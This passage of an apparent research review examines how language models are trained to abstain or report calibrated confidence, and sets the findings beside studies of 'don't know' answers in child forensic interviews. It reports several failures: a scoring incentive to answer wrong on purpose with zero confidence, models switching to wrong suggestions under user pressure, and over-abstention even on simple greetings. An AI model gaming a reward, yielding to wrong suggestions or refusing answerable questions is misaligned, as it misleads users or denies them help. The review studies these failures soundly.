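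Gao and colleagues report that KARL raised Llama's share of right answers by 4 percentage points over the untrained model. The right-or-wrong reward raised it by almost 18 points, so a user who can check the answers might prefer that model despite its many errors.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes how training uses the rewards. The reward is 1 for success, c for abstaining or another safe fallback, and 0 for an error, which puts the criterion at c. Some models collapsed when they were trained in the ordinary way, to maximise the average reward. In a simple maze task, the model almost never used the fallback when its reward was 0.1, and always used it when the reward was 0.3 or more.

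Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(probability of avoiding an error)

A slight increase in a very small probability raises its logarithm sharply. Training therefore still pushes a model strongly towards success when it has almost stopped answering, as long as some of its attempts succeed.

The logarithms also soften the criterion. If an answer would be right with probability p, the formula is highest when the model always answers if p is at least c, and otherwise answers with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p). For example, with c = 0.8 and a 20% chance of being right, the model should answer a quarter of the time. This policy limits the chance of a wrong answer on any question to 1 − c, which is 20% in this example.

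Arora and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3 4B, to answer at five levels of caution, each set by a sentence in the prompt. The least cautious instruction was to always attempt an answer, so researchers can get a forced report from the same trained model. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and reduced correct answers by 3.1 percentage points.

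The least cautious version got 20.9% right, and the most cautious got 17.8%. If the least cautious version answered every problem, the most cautious one withheld 89% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, a withholding ratio of about 6. The distance between the confidence curves is then about 2.3, far more than in the NQ experiments. Monitoring may be easier in mathematics because the working can show that the model is stuck or has made a mistake. In examples from Arora and colleagues, the model wrote before abstaining that it couldn't recall a technique or had found a discrepancy.

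### Rewarding stated confidence

Another approach is to require an answer every time and reward the model for judging it well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that result:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
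|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence q equals p. The model therefore gets a higher average reward by stating its confidence honestly and choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some other ways of scoring confidence would encourage deliberate errors. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

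Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions with supporting paragraphs, some of which they had removed so that the model often lacked information. The table compares their reward with ordinary right-or-wrong training:

| Method | Right | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated confidence | 39.7% | .54 | .53 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | .50 | .37 |
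| Right-or-wrong reward, probability of the answer's words | 63.0% | .72 | .36 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | .66 | .07 |
| Confidence reward, stated confidence | 62.1% | .69 | .03 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. The confidence reward improved discrimination, raising the AUROC to .69, and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The share of right answers hardly changed.

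On HotpotQA, the ordinarily trained model's word probabilities already provided a useful signal, with an AUROC of .72, so the confidence reward may mainly have taught the model to report information it already had. On six other tests, the confidence reward did better, at .68 compared with .60. The model always answers, so it has no withholding ratio until someone adds a threshold.

To fix collapse, Che and colleagues recommend the same general approach, which is to always require an answer during training, reward both correctness and honest confidence, and apply the threshold only when people use the model. The model can't learn to stop answering because abstaining isn't an option during training.

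They add that the reward for being right must count for more than the confidence score. If a model were rewarded only for honest confidence, then on a question it had a 30% chance of getting right, it could raise its score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence. With equal weights, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, an honest model's average reward is p² plus a constant, where p is its chance of being right. This reward barely rises with p when p is close to 0, so the model has little incentive to improve on its hardest questions.

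To test this fix, Che and colleagues gave correctness twice the weight. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's confidence then passed the threshold on about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and the share of right answers rose from 43% to 69%. The average squared error of its confidence fell from .27 to .22, but this measure combines calibration with resolution, so it doesn't show which improved. The confidence came from a probe of the model's internal activity, so the test doesn't establish whether the model could state it in words.

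### A learned policy or a threshold

A developer can train the model to decide when to abstain, or have it answer every question and withhold answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. Terven and colleagues tried both with Qwen3 14B. They applied thresholds to the model's own confidence and to the confidence of the separate checker described earlier. They also trained four versions of the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With this reward, the best criterion is to answer only when the probability of being right is above t.

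The table averages results on TriviaQA for criteria of 0.65 and 0.85. The quantity figures are calculated from the other two columns.

| Method | Questions answered | Error rate among answers | Quantity | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the criterion | 79.4% | 42.9% | 45% | −0.141 |
| Best version trained with reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 22% | 0.009 |
| Threshold on the original model's confidence, uncalibrated | 71.0% | 35.7% | 46% | −0.075 |
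| Same, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 16% | 0.024 |
| Threshold on the trained checker's confidence, calibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | 26% | 0.042 |

Calibrating the original confidence scores changed which answers passed the threshold but not how they ranked, so it only moved the criterion. The AUROC was .779 before and after. The checker improved discrimination between right and wrong answers, raising the AUROC to .852. Calculating a withholding ratio would require knowing what share of all the candidate answers were right, but the AUROC measures discrimination more directly.

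The requested criterion had little effect on the versions trained with reinforcement learning. When it rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the best version answered only 2 percentage points fewer questions, whereas the checker's threshold reduced the share answered from about 41% to 21%.

One reason may be that the size of the penalty has no effect on training when every response in a group is an answer. At t = 0.65, a right answer earns 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65. At t = 0.85, they earn 0.15 and −0.85. The difference is 1 in both cases, and only differences within a group affect the update. The model therefore learns the size of the penalty only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

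The comparison was unequal because each reinforcement learning run used 504 questions, while the checker used 2,000. Results also varied so much between runs that Terven and colleagues could not tell whether any of their changes to the reinforcement learning helped.

Arora and colleagues found the opposite ranking in mathematics. They compared GracefulRL with a model trained to state its confidence with the *Beyond Binary Rewards* method, withholding that model's answers when its confidence fell below a threshold. Across a range of thresholds, GracefulRL solved more problems at the same or lower error rates. The two studies used different models, questions and training methods, so neither shows that policies or thresholds are better in general. A threshold is easier to adjust after training, but its results depend on how well the confidence score ranks the answers.

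A threshold is also harder to apply when a task involves a series of decisions. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, where each move can end the game by uncovering a mine. The model earned a fallback reward if it avoided the mines without clearing the board. With c = 0.5, it won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for a model trained without a fallback reward. Extra caution alone would probably not increase wins, but the researchers suggest that learning to play safely led the model to positions that were easier to win from.

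## Whether the habit survives follow-up questions and new settings

Most of the experiments described so far recorded one reply to each question, but a police officer or chatbot user who gets the answer "I don't know" can ask again.

### "Don't know" in real interviews with children

*An Examination of "Don't Know" Responses in Forensic Interviews with Children* (Earhart, La Rooy and colleagues, 2014) examines 76 transcripts of interviews with children aged 4 to 13 who had reported sexual abuse. Police officers and social workers conducted the interviews in England and Wales between 1994 and 1997. In half of the interviews, the interviewer told the child that it was acceptable to say "I don't know", but no child practised saying it. The researchers matched each of these with an interview that lacked the instruction. The two groups were similar in the children's ages, the severity of the abuse,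 whether it had happened more than once, and how the child knew the suspect.

Children said "don't know" or something similar about as often with the instruction as without it, an average of 7.05 and 7.08 times per interview. However, the count ranged from 0 to 33 across interviews, so the instruction could have raised or lowered the average by two or three answers without the study detecting it.

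One possible reason is the lack of practice, which seemed to matter in laboratory studies. Another is how interviewers reacted. They accepted 71% of "don't know" answers. After 22% they kept asking about the same topic as if the child had not said it, and after 7% they openly pressed the child or suggested an answer. Interviewers who had given the instruction rejected 31% of these answers, compared with 27% for those who had not, which is not a significant difference. Many children were therefore told they could say "I don't know" and then had that answer rejected.

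After rejecting a "don't know", interviewers asked a riskier question 69% of the time, meaning one that was narrower or introduced new information. For example, they might follow "What colour was the car?" with "Was it blue or green?" They asked a more open question only 5% of the time. Children then gave an answer 81% of the time. These averages suggest that a typical interview contained one or two answers on points the child had just said they didn't know.

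Some of those answers may have been right, since a narrower question can remind a child of a detail. But children said "don't know" to 4% of questions that offered options, compared with 8% of questions using words like "when" and "where". As in the laboratory studies, the options may have encouraged guessing.

Earhart and colleagues found no sign that the children were reluctant to talk, although interviewers may have pressed them because they thought so. When the researchers accounted for interview length, children who said "don't know" more often gave slightly more detail, if anything.

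The study cannot show whether the instruction made children's accounts more accurate, because nobody knows exactly what happened to the children. Interviewers also chose whether to give the instruction, and matching can only account for differences the researchers recorded. The interviews contained few open questions and are about thirty years old. Results might differ in a modern interview where the child practises the rule and the interviewer respects it.

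### What a forced guess does to memory

Pressing a witness can also affect later interviews. Earhart and colleagues describe experiments by Pezdek, Sperry and Owens (2007) in which people had to guess and later recalled their guesses as part of what they had experienced. Their confidence in these false memories could grow over time. In later experiments, adults and children had to choose between two answers to a misleading question, and both groups repeated false details in a second interview. Chrobak and Zaragoza found in 2008 that people forced to invent entire events could later report them freely as real.

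In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, a forced guess damages monitoring, the witness's ability to judge whether an answer is correct. A guess the witness once doubted later feels like a memory, so a don't-know instruction in the second interview would come too late. This is a particular problem for children in abuse cases, because investigators often interview them more than once.

### A model's earlier guess

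A language model's parameters do not change during a conversation, so a forced guess does not alter what the model has learned or affect a new conversation that doesn't include it. Within the same conversation, however, the model computes each reply from the text so far, including its own earlier answers. The guess can therefore affect later replies, as if a witness had to reread a false statement before every question.

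*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested how a confident earlier answer from the assistant affects abstention. When the evidence was neutral, having that answer in the conversation lowered the abstention rate by 32 percentage points for Google's Gemma and 7 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Pressure from a user had a different effect. When the user insisted on a claim and the evidence was neutral, gpt-oss abstained 41 points more often and Qwen3.5 21 points more often, while Gemma hardly changed. This may not mean that the models resisted the pressure, because the user asked them to confirm the claim, and the researchers counted a reply that it could not be confirmed as an abstention.

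Earlier questions, as well as earlier answers, can affect whether a model abstains. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on conversations of up to nine turns that all ended in the same question. The model became worse at abstaining when the earlier questions were answerable or mixed, but not when they were all unanswerable. Children trained only on questions they should not answer were affected in the opposite direction and went on to withhold answers they knew.

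### Suggesting answers to a model that has abstained

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, used three sets of medical questions to test whether 17 models would keep to an abstention. Each model first chose between a wrong answer and "none of the above". If it chose "none of the above", the researchers offered a second answer, either right or wrong, and asked the model to stick or switch.

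A good model would switch to correct suggestions and reject wrong ones. The table gives the range across the three sets of questions. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that a user suggests correct and wrong answers equally often.

| Model | Switched to a right suggestion | Switched to a wrong suggestion | Share of adopted suggestions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89–93% | 4–21% | 81–96% |
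| GPT-4o | 91–94% | 15–53% | 64–86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86–93% | 39–60% | 61–70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 47–53% | 47–49% | 49–53% |
| Average of all 17 | 66–71% | 36–48% | 60–64% |

Qwen3 32B switched answers about half the time, whether the suggestion was right or wrong, so its switching did not indicate which suggestions were correct. GPT-5.2 did much better, but on two of the three sets it still accepted about one in five wrong suggestions.

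Models also kept to an abstention less often than to an answer. In a longer version of the test, the researchers suggested every wrong option in turn. GPT-5.2 chose the right answer and kept it to the end for 76–90% of questions. When the right answer was not available, it chose "none of the above" and kept it for only 49–70%. A patient who keeps suggesting diagnoses could therefore get a model to agree with a wrong one.

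"None of the above" is both an abstention and a claim about the listed options, so models might respond differently after a plain "I don't know". The researchers also invited the model to switch without giving it a reason. The interviewers did something similar when they kept questioning a child after a "don't know", but each of the researchers' new questions supplied a possible answer.

### Asking again without the option

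When a model abstains, researchers can ask for its best guess in a new session, as Kalai and colleagues did with SimpleQA. This shows what answer the model withheld and keeps the guess out of the original conversation.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic questions that asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some statements. The models answered once with only those two choices and once with "Unknown" as a third. Every conclusion in this part of the test was in fact true or false. The questions came from FLD, a set of artificial logic problems, some very long, and FOLIO, a set that people wrote in ordinary language. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates.

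| Model | Questions | Right without "Unknown" | Right with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Withholding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78% | 53% | 42% | 79% | 32% | 2.4 |
| | FOLIO | 87% | 75% | 19% | 60% | 13% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 62% | 23% | 69% | 81% | 63% | 1.3 |
| | FOLIO | 84% | 72% | 22% | 63% | 14% | 4.4 |
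| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | FLD | 77% | 54% | 39% | 69% | 29% | 2.4 |
| | FOLIO | 88% | 79% | 15% | 55% | 10% | 5.5 |

When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the questions the models had answered that way, the models got about 66% right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer these questions and abstained because the option was there. But blind guessing would get 50% right, so if the models either knew an answer or guessed blindly, they knew about a third of the answers. The ratios in the table also show that the models withheld wrong answers at more than twice the rate of right ones, except for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD.

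The researchers have stronger evidence that the option itself matters. When they replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose that word almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". One model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions had much less effect, and the models chose it at most 7% of the time.

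When asked why they had abstained, the models could give one of two reasons: they were unable to answer, or the question had no answer. They gave the second reason at least 94.6% of the time. An interviewer can learn something by asking a witness what a "don't know" meant, but these models' explanations were almost always wrong.

### From one kind of unanswerable question to another

A model that has learned to abstain when it lacks a fact may still answer a question that rests on a false assumption or leaves out necessary information. Wen and colleagues report conflicting evidence on whether abstention extends to new situations. The paper on R-Tuning, the fine-tuning method described earlier, argues that abstaining is a general skill that carries over between tasks, but Feng and colleagues found that models trained in a similar way struggled in new subject areas.

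Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, compared 20 models on 20 sets of questions, which include more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. They group the reasons for abstaining into six kinds:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question assumes something false
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the context lacks a necessary detail
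- the user's intention is unclear.

For example, a user might ask how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A second model judged whether each reply was an abstention, which included pointing out the problem or asking for clarification. It agreed with human judgements 88% of the time.

No model did well on every set of questions. Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but hardly ever on MediQ, a set of medical questions. They also had difficulty with questions that relied on false assumptions, concerned matters of opinion or lacked necessary details. Model size made almost no difference, even between the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

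Researchers tested versions of Tülu 3, an open model released at several stages of training. Fine-tuning on examples and on people's preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but made it worse when the context lacked a necessary detail. The examples may have contained few questions of that kind.

Some evidence suggests that models have a common internal mechanism for abstention. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) used only question-answering tests to identify a pattern of internal activity linked to abstention. Strengthening this pattern made models abstain on 88–98% of subjective questions, ambiguous questions and questions about recent facts, up from 0–44%. But it also made them abstain on 64–90% of friendly conversational openers. When greeted with "Hey man, what's up?", a Llama model replied that there was no previous conversation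 or context. The pattern therefore seems to represent a general tendency to withhold a response rather than a way of detecting whether a question has an answer.

Newer models are still inconsistent at abstaining. *CausalDS* (2026) tests whether models can reason about causes and recognise when they lack the information to answer a question. In one part of the test, most models got every answerable question right, but their scores on questions that called for abstention ranged from 20.5% to 100%. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on every kind of question. A model can recognise a problem when asked about it directly but overlook it when asked for a number. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly abstained on 87% of questions about whether an effect could be identified, but on only 11% of those that asked it to estimate the effect.

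*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the right option with a wrong one. Abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, when it should have risen sharply. The largest increases were about 11 points, for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With the right option present, abstention had ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. How often a model abstained therefore depended far more on its general readiness to abstain than on whether the right answer was there. A model that does not know the subject would abstain in both cases, which may explain part of this result.

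Most of this research uses English questions with short answers, so it provides little evidence on whether the habit carries over to other languages or to long answers. The fine-tuning on long answers described earlier carried over to short questions, but it also increased over-abstention.

### How training in reasoning affects abstention

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where every problem has an answer that a program can check. One might expect this training to help a model detect missing information.

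Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the models they were built from. Abstention on unanswerable questions was 24% lower on average after reasoning training, and it fell even in mathematics and science. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its answers to answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

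Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and rewarded only right answers. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% afterwards. The prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, so the training had made it less likely to follow that instruction.

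The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. They made these by, for example, deleting a necessary detail. The table shows the results for the same Qwen model:

| Test | Measure | Trained on answerable problems only | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems | Declined | 8% | 85% |
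| Unanswerable factual questions | Declined | 9% | 99% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Right | 90% | 85% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | Right | 72% | 72% |
| Competition mathematics (AMC 2023) | Right | 57% | 50% |

The training carried over from mathematics to factual questions, but Shi and colleagues tested only unanswerable factual questions. The model may therefore have learned to decline almost any question that was not mathematics. When trained on the same mixture, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely learned to abstain. It needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems.

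Reasoning models often detect that something is missing and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that some models expressed uncertainty in their working and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal activity reflects whether a problem can be solved, even when their replies do not. These models fail more at control than at monitoring, like a witness who has doubts and ignores them.

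Research from 2026 mostly confirms these findings. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Relative to how well they answered, the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than the ordinary ones, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. They needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, and much of the rest may have been redundant.

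The researchers also gave some of the questions to people online and analysed 83 participants' results. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than these people. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they saw examples of unanswerable questions first and had to say whether each question was answerable before trying to solve it. This is similar to the "not shown" option that helped witnesses in the Polish experiment.

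*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests whether models abstain when instructions to robots are unsuitable. GPT-5.4 abstained less often in this test at higher levels of reasoning effort. But GPT-6 Astra got perfect scores in *CausalDS*, so a strong model can abstain reliably on at least some difficult reasoning questions.

### Turning an instruction into a habit

In AbstentionBench, a system prompt (instructions given to a model before the conversation begins) improved abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, without many more mistaken abstentions. The effect normally ends when the prompt is removed. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, tried to make it permanent with a single training question.

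The question was how much a 36-minute payphone call cost, but it left out the initial rate. The researchers made two copies of a model and instructed only one to answer answerable questions and abstain on the others. The uninstructed copy attempted the question 32 times, and training moved its predictions at each word closer to those of the instructed copy. The researchers repeated this ten times and never told either copy that the question had no answer.

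They then tested the models on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science. The table gives the results for Qwen3 4B:

| Version | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Answerable questions right | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no instruction | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Original, with the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed questions | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
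| Trained on the payphone question | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

The model trained on one question abstained more reliably without the instruction than the original did with it, but it answered about three fewer of every hundred answerable questions correctly. The improvement depended on the training question lacking an initial rate. When the researchers restored the rate and trained on the answerable version, abstention on unanswerable questions stayed at 46%.

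The choice of question also mattered. Six other unanswerable questions produced abstention rates from 47% to 83%, and two of them had almost no effect. In the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters), the payphone question worked less well than the instruction. Li and Gu trained on a missing detail and tested mainly on questions with missing information, so their results do not show that the habit would also stop a model from inventing a birthday it had never learned.
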